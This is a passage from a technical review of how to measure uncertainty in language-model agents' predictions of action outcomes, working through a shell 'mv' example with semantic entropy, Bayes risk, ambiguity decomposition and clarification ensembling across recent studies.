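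Tomov and colleagues prove that when exactly one outcome is correct, the minimum Bayes risk can't exceed the average loss of the model's samples measured against the truth. This holds because the truth is one of the candidate answers. In the `mv` example, half the samples are wrong if `archive` is a directory, 70 per cent if nothing has that name, and 80 per cent if it is a file. The minimum Bayes risk is therefore 0.5, and at least half the samples are wrong in every case. But ten identical samples have a risk of zero and may still all be wrong. A risk of 0.5 also doesn't show that the most common prediction is wrong, since the directory outcome may be the true one.

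The choice of loss also determines which answer is best, and the best answer can be a compromise that no sample supports. If five samples predict that a command will delete no files and five predict that it will delete 100, a prediction of 50 has the lowest average squared error. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli found the same effect in text (*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, 2025). In one of their examples, a customer-service model must reply with either repair steps or a draft email, and a standard similarity score selects a reply that mixes the two. They also built 3,000 sets of candidate replies that differed in purpose, emotion or layout. The selected reply was the best of those that shared its purpose, emotion or layout in 36 per cent of cases with one standard score and 48 per cent with another.

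For an agent, a compromise between predicted outcomes may be physically impossible. Tomov and colleagues treat some answers as sets of facts and keep each fact that appears in at least half of the samples. In five of the ten `mv` samples, `archive` is a directory with the report inside, and in the other five it is an ordinary file. Their rule would keep both facts, even though `archive` can't be both at once.

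Wang and Holmes tested their measure on question answering and translation, not on outcome predictions. For the questions, they used GPT-4o mini to rate how well two answers agreed and estimated the expected loss from ten samples per question. They checked calibration by comparing the expected loss with the answers' actual loss. The expected loss was generally better calibrated than the probabilities that the models gave when prompted, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common human falsehoods. Wang and Holmes caution that simpler scores may do better if the model's distribution is badly miscalibrated.

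They also estimate how much of the loss further information could remove. The model generates the extra information itself, and the estimate is the expected loss without that information minus the expected loss with it. In their translation test, the extra information was more example translations. They used the estimate to choose which sentences to translate with a more compute-intensive prompt containing 128 examples instead of 4. With two GPT-4o models, this worked better than choosing at random, while choosing by total uncertainty did not always beat random choice.

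Wang and Holmes suggest that the extra information could also be the answer to a clarifying question. For `mv`, it could be an imagined directory listing. If predictions made with the same listing agree, whichever listing is used, the risk falls from 0.5 to zero and the agent has good reason to run `ls`. If the outcome depends on chance, no listing will reduce the risk.

### Regrouping the `mv` samples

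Decision-relevant equivalence treats two predicted outcomes as the same when they call for the same choice or carry the same loss. For an agent that only has to protect existing data, moving the report into a folder and renaming it are equivalent. The ten samples then fall into eight that predict no loss and two that predict an overwrite, and the entropy is

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}.$$

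The other 0.53 nats of the original 1.03 came from disagreement between moving and renaming. Merging those two groups is a mistake if outcomes must have the same meaning to count as the same, but for this agent it only removes a distinction that doesn't affect its decision.

An agent with a different purpose needs to group the same ten samples differently. If its next command has to open the report, it needs to know whether the path is `archive/report.txt` or `archive`. A rename and an overwrite both leave the report at `archive`, so for this purpose they count as the same outcome.

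| What the agent needs to know | Groups | Votes | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether existing data survives | Kept; lost | 8–2 | 0.50 |
| Where the report will be | `archive/report.txt`; `archive` | 5–5 | 0.69 |
| Both | Moved; renamed; overwritten | 5–3–2 | 1.03 |

Two outcomes may justify the same choice but differ in how much is lost. Overwriting a scratch file and overwriting the only copy of a thesis may both be reasons to make a backup first. An agent that only has to choose between making a backup and going ahead can group them together. If it can check only a few of its commands, it also needs to know which loss would be worse.

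### Why entropy is not enough

Even grouping outcomes by consequence leaves out how bad each consequence is. For example, each of four commands might lose either a certain number of files or none.

| Command | Chance of loss | Files lost | Expected loss | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 20 | 0.50 |
| B | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 0.10 |
| C | 80% | 100 | 80 | 0.50 |
| D | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

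Commands A and B have the same expected loss, but A has about five times the entropy. A gate that blocked commands with entropy above 0.3 would stop A and allow B. It would also allow D, the most damaging of the four, because the model predicts with high confidence that the files will disappear. Commands A and C have equal entropy, but C's expected loss is four times A's.

A loss function can also reverse the majority vote. Suppose each lost file adds 1 to the loss, as does an unnecessary backup, and only two of ten samples predict that command A will lose data. The expected loss is 20 if the agent assumes that the data is safe, but 0.8 if it assumes otherwise, because the backup is unnecessary 80 per cent of the time. The best single answer is therefore "data lost". How large an expected loss should stop an agent depends on how much effort checking takes.

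Expected loss is also estimated from the samples, so, like entropy, it can miss rare outcomes. Even if the model correctly assigns a 2 per cent probability to command B's loss, there is about an 82 per cent chance that none of ten samples will include it, and both the entropy and the estimated loss will then be zero.

### Rules for comparing predictions

The simplest working rule is to extract the fields that matter and compare them exactly. For a file command, these might be the exit code, the set of paths, and whether each old file keeps its contents. Sets have no order, so the two folder listings match, and a timestamp is ignored unless it is one of the fields. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026), a related study of the calls that models write to software tools, found that entailment worked badly on such structured text. Exact matching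 worked better, and comparing the parsed structure of the calls improved the scores further. These calls are proposed actions, and Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task as well as their meaning.

A language model can judge whether two free-text predictions count as the same. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge that compares a predicted state with the real one. The judge may excuse a missing or incorrect detail only if it probably wouldn't affect the agent's next decision, and it must reject a description too generic to be useful. A judge could compare two sampled predictions using the same instructions.

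#### Running the samples

Programs allow a more direct test, because a computer can run them. A function that finds the largest number in a list may differ from one that finds the smallest by a single `<` sign. Comparisons of their text group the two together, even though their outputs usually differ. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares what sampled programs do. It samples 100 programs for each task and runs them all on up to 20 inputs. By default, half of these inputs are boundary values, such as zero or an empty list, and a language model writes the rest as typical cases. The method doesn't need the correct outputs.

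The similarity $W_{ij}$ of two programs is the fraction of inputs on which they return the same value or raise the same type of error. With $N$ programs, the score is the entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the matrix $W/N$, divided by its maximum:

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k.$$

If programs in the same group always behave identically and programs in different groups never match, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the samples. The score is then count-based semantic entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1, and ten programs that split 5–3–2 score 0.45. Partial agreement also lowers the score. Two programs that match on 16 of 20 inputs score 0.47, whereas a strict grouping would separate them and give the maximum of 1.

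Researchers still have to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Ren and colleagues treat two programs that both time out as different, because neither produces an output to compare. On one task, DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for writing code, produced a correct but extremely slow solution. The runs timed out, so the uncertainty score was high even though the programs were similar.

Ren and colleagues tested eight models on four programming benchmarks and found rank correlations between their uncertainty score and Pass@1 ranging from −0.495 to −0.987. Pass@1 normally means the probability that one sampled program passes all the tests, but they also describe it as a yes-or-no result for the program returned. They probably used the probability, because a yes-or-no result could produce a correlation of −0.987 only if nearly all the uncertainty scores also took one of two values. If so, part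 of the correlation follows from how the two measures are calculated. When most samples are correct, the share that passes is about the size of the largest group, and that size also largely determines the entropy.

They count a task as solved if at least one of the sampled programs passes, even if the other 99 fail. Their AUROC, which ranged from 0.541 to 0.919, therefore measures how well the score picks out tasks where every sampled program fails. It doesn't measure how well the score detects individual wrong programs either. The AUROC fell from 0.782 with 100 programs to 0.635 with five.

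These results are about programs that a model writes, not its predictions of what an action will do. An agent can rarely use the same test on its predictions. If it can safely run `mv` on a copy of the folder, it will observe the effect and won't need to sample predictions of it.

#### Training predictions to show the difference

Web pages present another difficulty, because most of a page stays the same after a click. If a world model reproduces the whole page, the one change that matters may be hard to find, and if it writes a summary, it may leave that change out. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a world model to describe how the result of one action differs from the results of others. The full dataset, part of which was held out for testing, contains 7,730 points at which recorded agents had taken different actions from the same page. The world model predicts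 the result of one action. Another language model, the judge, then receives the prediction and two real pages, one that followed this action and one that followed a different action. The world model gets a reward if the judge picks the right page. The judge doesn't see the task, the original page or the action, so the prediction must contain the difference.

On examples held out from training, the judge picked the right page 80.80 per cent of the time using the new model's predictions. It scored 74.51 per cent with predictions from WebDreamer-7B and 70.17 per cent with those from WebWorld-8B, two existing web world models. The most informative comparison is with a copy of the same base model trained on the same data to reproduce the full page structure, which reached 47.77 per cent, no better than guessing between two pages. The base model without extra training reached 62.86 per cent. The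 new model also beat WebDreamer and WebWorld with two judges not used in training, although its lead shrank to about three points with one of them.

The predictions also improved decisions. A separately trained model ranked the preferred action above four alternatives in 55.80 per cent of cases without predicted states, 67.63 per cent with WebWorld's and 72.70 per cent with the new model's. In a full test on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites, GPT-4o completed 13.94 per cent of tasks when it proposed one action at a time. Proposing five and ranking them raised this to 21.82 per cent, and adding the predicted states raised it to 28.48 per cent. All the training data came from one family of simulated websites, so the gains may not extend to others.

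These tests evaluate outcome predictions but don't measure disagreement among samples. The training method also may not teach the distinctions that disagreement depends on, because it rewards a model for telling apart the results of different actions. The three possible outcomes of `mv` all follow from the same action, run in folders that the prompt doesn't distinguish. A world model could learn to describe how moving a file differs from deleting it without learning to mention whether the move overwrites anything.

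### Who decides which differences matter?

The main objection to grouping by consequence is that someone must already know which consequences matter. An agent that considers only data loss would group moving and renaming together. But a later command that opens `archive/report.txt` will fail if the file was renamed, and the 8–2 vote doesn't reflect that risk. People may also fail to anticipate some harms, such as a permissions change that stops another program from reading the file.

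One reply is that every measure requires this choice. A researcher needs a rule for comparing predictions with what happened before calling any of them wrong, so every AUROC depends on such a rule. Entailment is one rule, and it treats every difference in meaning as important. Wang and Holmes add that it is often reasonable to assume access to the utility function or a stand-in for it. The rule for grouping samples should match the rule for scoring them. For example, an agent might group samples that split between moving and renaming as "data kept". If the researcher then marks the prediction wrong because the path was different, it will look like a confident error, although the agent never tried to predict the path.

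An agent can also postpone the choice of grouping by storing the detailed predictions and regrouping them when a new decision makes another difference important. Merging groups never increases entropy, so if all the samples agree under the finest grouping, they agree under every coarser one. Regrouping doesn't help with details that the predictions leave out, such as the file's permissions.

A model can also learn from training which differences matter. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) builds a world model's training targets from what the agent needs for its current decision. This raised success rates by up to 6.3 percentage points in one environment and 6.2 in another, compared with training on the full next observation. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), the model labels a proposed step as critical, exploratory or noisy, based on the step's effect on later progress. Repeated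 samples of such a label could be compared without judging whether their meanings match, but the label wouldn't show which outcome the model predicted.

Both approaches rely on a model to judge what matters, and that model may also be wrong. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models as advisers to an agent in a simulated world of cities and armies. By the benchmark's estimates, Opus and Sol improved the agent's decisions more than Kimi did, even though they scored lower than Kimi on one of its forecasting tests. In one game, the agent had treated a conditional probability of loss as a certainty, and Opus's advice corrected the error and saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended a tax increase to pay for defences against a threat that never came, and the agent's research suffered.

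## Does disagreement mean the forecast is wrong, or that the question is ambiguous?

After an agent has grouped its `mv` predictions, it may still have a 5–3–2 split without knowing why. The model may know the command poorly, or it may know the command well but lack a fact about the folder. Researchers have studied a similar problem in question answering, where some questions have several correct answers and a model that knows all of them will also give varied responses. All the experimental results in this section come from such questions, so they apply to outcome predictions only by analogy.

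### When only one answer is correct

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, an earlier paper than their work on minimum Bayes risk, prove that disagreement tracks a model's errors when each question has one correct answer. They also prove that this guarantee disappears when a question has several. They write $p^*$ for the true distribution over answers and $p$ for the model's distribution, with answers grouped by meaning. The model's total uncertainty is then

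$$-\sum_k p^*_k \log p_k = H(p^*) + \sum_k p^*_k \log \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}.$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which measures the spread among the correct answers. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and equals zero only when the two match. Mutual information instead compares several models with one another.

If only one answer is correct, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. A split vote then always indicates epistemic uncertainty. In the 5–3–2 vote, no outcome has a share above 0.5, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. It is 1.20 nats if the command renames the file and 1.61 if it overwrites one.

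Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong. But a model with a small average loss can't make that mistake often. Let $\bar{L}$ be the average of $-\log p(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the correct answer, and call a prediction confident if its entropy is at most some threshold. Every confident prediction then gives its favourite answer a probability of at least some value $\gamma$, and Tomov and colleagues' bound is

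$$\Pr\big(p(y^*) \ge \gamma \mid \text{confident}\big) \ge 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(\text{confident})}.$$

An entropy threshold of about 0.33 nats makes $\gamma$ about 0.9. If half of a model's predictions are confident and its average loss is 0.2, at least 83 per cent of the confident ones favour the correct answer. With an average loss of 1.2, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. So low disagreement is a reason to trust a prediction only if the model already predicts well on that kind of question. An agent can't assume that a model predicts the outcomes of shell commands well just because it does well on trivia.

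### When several answers are correct

Suppose now that the true distribution can take any shape. It might equal the model's distribution, and then the model has no epistemic uncertainty. Or it might put all its weight on the answer to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and then the epistemic uncertainty is at least $\log K$ for $K$ possible answers. The samples are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can distinguish the cases.

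Many different folders could match the `mv` prompt, for example. If `archive` is a directory in half of them, absent in 30 per cent and a file in 20 per cent, a 5–3–2 vote is a perfect forecast given the prompt. The same vote has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.61 nats, above $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, if `archive` is a file in all of them.

Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three models are each certain of a different answer, and the true distribution is uniform over those three answers. The mutual information is at its maximum, yet the average of the models' predictions matches the true distribution exactly.

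To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known $p^*$. They took questions with several answers from two datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated each answer's probability from how often Wikipedia states the corresponding fact. For example, one question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. They counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They then measured how often, given two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also had the higher epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would score 0.5, as with the AUROC.

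| Dataset | Semantic entropy, six models | Mutual information, two sets of three models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one answer | 0.73–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| MAQA questions with estimated $p^*$ | 0.52–0.59 | 0.50–0.51 |
| AmbigQA questions with estimated $p^*$ | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.60 |

The fall is large, but these figures do not measure how well the scores detect wrong answers. A model could name oxygen 98 per cent of the time and split the rest between heat and fuel. Every answer would be correct and would satisfy someone who asked for one component, but the model's epistemic uncertainty would be about 2.2 nats because its distribution is far from the Wikipedia frequencies. Those frequencies are also a proxy, although Tomov and colleagues obtained similar distributions from a different collection of text.

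### One folder, one outcome

An agent's `mv` command differs from the fire-triangle question because it will have only one effect in the folder where the agent runs it. Whether the theorem about single answers applies depends on what information the true distribution $p^*$ is conditioned on. Given the full state of the folder, only one outcome is possible, so $H(p^*)$ is zero and a split vote means the model gave the real outcome a low probability. If $p^*$ is conditioned only on the prompt, several outcomes are possible, and the split may be the best forecast available.

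For a deterministic command, then, disagreement is a good reason to expect that a sampled forecast may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the model is flawed. If the prompt omits the type of `archive`, even a perfect world model's most common forecast will be wrong in half of the folders in the example above. Adding a directory listing to the prompt would help.

Chance is a different case, because no listing can reveal an outcome that is not yet fixed. For a fair die, the simplest example, the correct forecast gives each face a probability of one sixth and has an entropy of $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats. Any guess at the face will be wrong five times in six, even though the forecaster knows everything there is to know. A worse model might give the face 4 a probability of 0.5 and each other face 0.1. Its entropy is lower, at 1.50 nats, but its epistemic uncertainty has risen from zero to 0.24. A gate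 that treats low entropy as a sign of reliability would favor the worse model. Tomov and colleagues found the same reversal in their data. On the questions with the most spread among correct answers, many of the uncertainty scores were lower when the model was further from the truth.

Researchers also don't need the Wikipedia counts for dice and similar events, since the true probabilities follow from the description of the event. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) evaluates models and their calibration against exact ground-truth uncertainty, and *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) distinguishes a model's certainty about its tokens from probability in probabilistic scenarios. This distinction matters for predicting outcomes that involve chance. For example, if a model predicts a profit in all ten samples for the stock that pays one with probability 0.6, it appears certain of a profit that fails to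 occur 40 per cent of the time.

### Adding ambiguity to an error predictor

If ambiguity weakens the link between disagreement and error, a program that has information about which questions are ambiguous should predict errors better. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested this with six uncertainty scores, five models and three datasets. One of its example questions, from AmbigQA, is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Dyslexia" and "anagram" are both acceptable answers, so a model that alternates between them has made no mistake.

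Their baseline is a small neural network that takes one or more uncertainty scores and predicts whether the answer is wrong. They then trained a second network to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous. In one design, that estimate sets the weights of two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. In another, it adjusts the predicted risk of error directly.

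The measure of success was the prediction rejection ratio. A program discards answers in order of uncertainty, and the ratio compares the resulting gain in quality with the gain from a perfect ordering. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The results below are for Qwen3-14B, an open model, with two weighted error predictors.

| Scores used | Dataset | Baseline | With estimated ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
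|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Semantic energy | AmbigQA | 0.392 | 0.520 | 0.460 |
| All six scores | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| All six scores | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Semantic energy is a variant that uses the model's raw output scores instead of probabilities. Two of these gains exceed 10 points, but the gain shrinks to about one or two points when the predictor already has all six scores. On a third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, the result for semantic entropy rose from 0.086 to 0.533 with one design and fell to −0.545 with the other. Staliūnaitė and colleagues advise caution about this dataset, which has only 234 training questions.

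They also found that the scores predict errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. The error rate rose strongly with semantic entropy on questions with little estimated ambiguity, but was similar at low and high entropy on highly ambiguous questions.

The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because estimated ambiguity often helped more than the labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a continuous estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The ambiguity network may also detect how difficult a question is, and one result on TriviaQA supports this. The ratio for a score based on repeated prompting was 0.204 at baseline, 0.196 with the ambiguity labels and 0.568 with the network's estimates. If ambiguity alone were responsible, the labels should have helped too. The researchers also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions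 that they report results for, which may make the results look better than they would on new questions.

Semantic entropy does not reliably detect ambiguity either. Used alone to separate ambiguous from clear questions with Llama-3.1-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.54 on AmbigQA, 0.56 on TriviaQA and 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions. The model's internal activations did better on AmbigQA, at 0.71 to 0.73. High semantic entropy therefore does not justify an agent asking the user what they meant, since an unambiguous prompt is nearly as likely to produce it.

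### Why MAQA found that consistency holds up

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They wrote or adapted 2,042 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, each with more than one answer. They measured consistency as the share of matching pairs among five responses. On general knowledge, its AUROC for detecting incorrect answers, averaged over five models, was 0.810 for questions with one answer and 0.788 for questions with several. Over all three subjects, it was 0.787 and 0.781. Entropy's AUROC fell more on general knowledge, from 0.749 to 0.682, though Yang and colleagues still consider entropy useful.

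Most of the conflict with *The Illusion of Certainty* comes from how the researchers asked the questions. A typical MAQA question asks who the judges were in the first season of "Britain's Got Talent", and only a list of all three is fully correct. A model that knows the judges can give the same list every time, so the condition for Tomov and colleagues' guarantee nearly holds. When Tomov and colleagues used MAQA questions, they asked for only one of the several answers, so a model that knew them all could give a different one each time.

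The studies also differ in what they tested and how they computed entropy. Yang and colleagues tested whether scores pick out wrong answers, while Tomov and colleagues tested whether scores track distance from a true distribution. Yang and colleagues computed entropy over the possible first tokens of each answer, without sampling or grouping by meaning.

One comparison suggests that ambiguous wording weakens consistency as a sign of reliability less than a request for many answers does. With Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA, consistency had an AUROC of 0.823 for questions with one answer and 0.825 for those with several. Yang and colleagues explain that an ambiguous question usually still asks for a single answer, so the model picks one reading and answers that.

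Following MAQA, an agent's prompt can ask for every possible effect of `mv report.txt archive` and the condition for each, instead of asking what the command will do. A model that knows the command should list the same three cases in every sample, even without a directory listing. If the lists differ, the model probably does not know how `mv` works. This would distinguish ignorance of the command from missing information about the directory before the agent accesses the file system, but the evidence for it comes from factual questions, and MAQA tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

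### When ambiguity produces agreement

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses 539 sets of three related questions, drafted by GPT-5 and checked by people, to separate the causes of uncertainty. The first question in each set has one correct answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third lacks a necessary detail, such as the name of the person it refers to, so nobody can answer it without asking for clarification.

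When several answers were valid, uncertainty scores rose even for correct responses. For example, if a question has four equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, each answer has a score of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, even though the model has no gap in its knowledge. On the ambiguous questions, however, scores stayed lower than for ordinary wrong answers. The models almost never produced a clarifying question and instead repeatedly answered the same reading of the question.

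Averaged over five models, semantic entropy had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.589 on the clear questions, 0.429 on the questions with several valid answers, and 0.444 on a mixture of clear and ambiguous ones. The ratio for the mixture depends on a strict marking rule that counts any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, however sensible. But the rule suits an agent that is about to act irreversibly on a guess.

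This helps explain how ambiguity can make semantic entropy a poor predictor of errors while barely changing its average level. Some ambiguous questions produce varied answers and others produce false agreement, so average entropy is a weak sign of ambiguity.

World models may do the same. In most of a model's training examples of `mv report.txt archive`, `archive` may be a directory. The model could then predict in all ten samples that the file moves into a directory, and the score would be low even though the prompt doesn't establish that `archive` is one. Goloburda and colleagues did not test predictions about actions, and they left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

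### Clarification ensembling

A more direct approach is to supply the missing detail and see how this affects the answers. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with clarifications written by a language model. The method has four steps.

1. A language model receives the prompt $X$ and writes several clarifications $C$, each of which settles the ambiguity in a different way. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" means the United States.
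2. The program adds each clarification to the prompt and samples answers to the result. Hou and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 0.5.
3. A language model groups the answers by meaning, and the shares of the groups give an answer distribution for each clarification.
4. The program averages these distributions and splits the entropy of the average into two parts.

With $q$ for the estimated distributions and $X \oplus C$ for the prompt with a clarification added, the split is

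$$H\big(q(Y \mid X)\big) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{q(C \mid X)}\Big[H\big(q(Y \mid X \oplus C)\big)\Big].$$

The mutual information $I(Y; C \mid X)$ measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, and Hou and colleagues use it as the aleatoric part. The last term is the disagreement that remains once the prompt is clear. They attribute it to the model's lack of knowledge, assuming that ambiguity is the only aleatoric source. The formula has the same structure as the decomposition over many models, but the two terms swap roles.

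An agent could apply the same formula to missing state by using possible states as the clarifications. Suppose the clarification model gives a weight of 0.5 to `archive` being a directory, 0.3 to it being absent and 0.2 to it being an ordinary file. The world model predicts the right effect in the first two cases. In the third, half of its samples predict an overwrite and half an error message. The average distribution over the four outcomes is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.17 nats. Of this, $0.2 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.14$ nats remains after clarification, and the other 1.03 nats comes from the missing state. The agent learns that a directory listing would remove most of the disagreement, and that the world model's predictions are split on the one case that destroys data.

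Hou and colleagues tested whether the mutual information identifies ambiguous inputs. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA and a new dataset, AmbigInst, of tasks with ambiguous instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers. The table gives AUROCs for separating ambiguous from clear inputs.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Mutual information, clarifications from a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
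| Mutual information, the dataset's own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The semantic entropy result on AmbigQA is almost the same as the 0.54 that Staliūnaitė and colleagues reported for a different model. The last row shows that the decomposition works well when the clarifications are good, and that finding the right ones is the main difficulty. The relevant states for `mv` are few and well documented, but a model predicting the result of a click on an unfamiliar website may fail to identify the state that matters.

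Hou and colleagues also tried the method as a way to ask users what they mean. For each ambiguous input, they picked one acceptable answer as the one the user wanted, then checked whether any of the clarified prompts produced it. At least one did for a larger share of inputs than the original prompt did, and that share rose as they added clarifications. The improvement was larger on AmbigInst than on AmbigQA. This was a simulation, in which no real user chose a clarification and no agent acted on the choice. It shows that the list of clarifications would often include a useful one, but not that an agent would ask at the right time. Goloburda and colleagues found that models almost never ask unprompted, which suggests that a gate would have to trigger the question.

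### Should an agent compare readings or answers?

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that clarification ensembling is an unreliable way to measure ambiguity because it infers how many readings a prompt has from differences in the answers, which also depend on what the model knows. They prove that the resulting estimate, a mutual information, can be too low or too high. It is zero when the model gives the same answers whatever the clarification, even if the readings differ, and above zero for a prompt with only one reading if the model responds differently to two clarifications that mean the same thing.

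Both failures could affect predictions about `mv`. A world model might predict a move into `archive` even when the prompt describes `archive` as an ordinary file, which would make the command look safe and unambiguous. It might also respond differently to "`archive` is a directory" and "`archive` is a folder", which would make a known state look uncertain.

Nahum and colleagues' alternative measures ambiguity without generating answers. A model writes clarifications, a program groups those that express the same reading, and the entropy over the groups is the score. Across three benchmarks of text questions, questions about images and database queries, its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that generate answers. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The gain in AUROC is small, and both figures are low enough that an agent relying on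 either kind of method would often ask for clarification needlessly or fail to ask when it should.

An agent can compare predicted outcomes to determine when a clarification would change its decision, provided that the world model distinguishes the cases correctly. It cannot determine this from a count of readings. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same whether one measures to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. They still regard the question as ambiguous, because the difference could matter later in the conversation. But an agent that only has to protect existing data can ignore the difference between moving and renaming.

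### Resampling after `ls`

An agent in a shell can inspect the folder, add what it finds to the prompt, and sample ten new predictions. If the new predictions agree, the earlier disagreement probably came from information about the folder that was missing from the prompt. If they still disagree, the likely causes are the model's ignorance or real randomness in the outcome.

The listing has to contain the fact that decides the outcome. Plain `ls` prints only names. If `archive` is among them, a rename is no longer possible, but the samples may still split about 7–3 between a move and an overwrite. The option `-F` resolves this disagreement by adding a slash after each directory's name, which shows whether `archive` is a directory. An agent that stopped at plain `ls` might wrongly attribute the disagreement to the model.

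Suppose that `ls -F` shows `archive` as an ordinary file. The invented votes below illustrate how to interpret the new samples.

| New predictions | Entropy in nats | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 overwrite | 0 | The original split came from missing state |
| 6 overwrite, 4 move | 0.67 | The model misreads the listing or does not know the command |
| 10 move | 0 | The model agrees with itself but contradicts the listing |

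The last row shows why the agent should check the direction of the vote as well as its spread.

Before using a world model, a developer can test whether its predictions disagree because of model error or because the outcome itself varies. The test is to run the command several times in identical copies of the folder. If every run gives the same result but the predictions still differ, the disagreement comes from model error. If the results vary between runs, some disagreement among the predictions is correct.

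Ten samples are enough to detect a large change. If the listing had no effect and the model's true probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ten new samples would all agree by chance only about 0.1 per cent of the time, and at least eight would agree about 5.6 per cent of the time. An 8–2 vote is therefore much weaker evidence than a unanimous one that the listing made the difference.

Agreement might also increase because the prompt became longer or looked more like a terminal session. Nahum and colleagues' point about equivalent clarifications is a reason to check this. The developer can add a listing of an unrelated folder and resample. If the split disappears then too, something other than the deciding fact removed it.

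A listing can also increase disagreement. Suppose that nine of ten samples first predict a move, on the assumption that `archive` is a directory, giving an entropy of 0.33 nats. The listing then shows that `archive` is an ordinary file, and the samples split 5–5 over what `mv` does in that case, which raises the entropy to 0.69. This does not contradict Hou and colleagues' formula, which guarantees lower entropy only on average over the possible clarifications. The listing corrected a false assumption about the folder and exposed a gap in the model's knowledge of `mv`.

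## How often is a model wrong with every sample agreeing?

If a listing shows that `archive` is an ordinary file and all ten samples still predict a move into it, the entropy is zero and the prediction is a self-consistent error. The studies in this section counted such errors in answers to trivia, science and mathematics questions, not in outcome predictions, so the rates they report are only a rough guide for agents.

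### Spread under one model's beliefs

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, set out what semantic entropy leaves out. They take one model with parameters $w$ and compare it with other models $\tilde{w}$, weighted by how well each fits the training data. For meanings $c$ and a prompt $x$, the total uncertainty is

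$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\Big[-\sum_c p(c \mid x, w) \log p(c \mid x, \tilde{w})\Big] = H\big(p(c \mid x, w)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\Big[\sum_c p(c \mid x, w) \log \frac{p(c \mid x, w)}{p(c \mid x, \tilde{w})}\Big].$$

The semantic entropy $H$ depends only on the model that produced the samples. The last term measures how far that model is from the others that might be right. This term is hard to estimate for a model with billions of parameters, and sampling one model does not estimate it.

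For example, a world model may give the move a probability of 1. Half of the plausible alternative models also give it a probability of 1, and the other half give it only 0.1. The entropy is zero, but the last term is $0.5 \times \ln 10$, or 1.15 nats. Drawing 1,000 samples instead of ten would still give an entropy of zero.

Aichberger and colleagues' own method searches for alternative answers instead of relying on chance. It finds the words that matter most to an answer's meaning, replaces them with other fairly probable words, and has the model complete the new sentence. It then weights each new answer by its probability under the model. This could reveal an overwrite with a probability of 5 per cent, which ten ordinary samples would probably miss. But if the model gives the overwrite almost no probability, the weighted entropy stays close to zero.

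### Errors that survive fifteen samples

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model repeats its wrong answers. The model first answers a question with greedy decoding, and if that answer is wrong, it answers 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. The error is called self-consistent if all 16 answers entail one another, and inconsistent otherwise.

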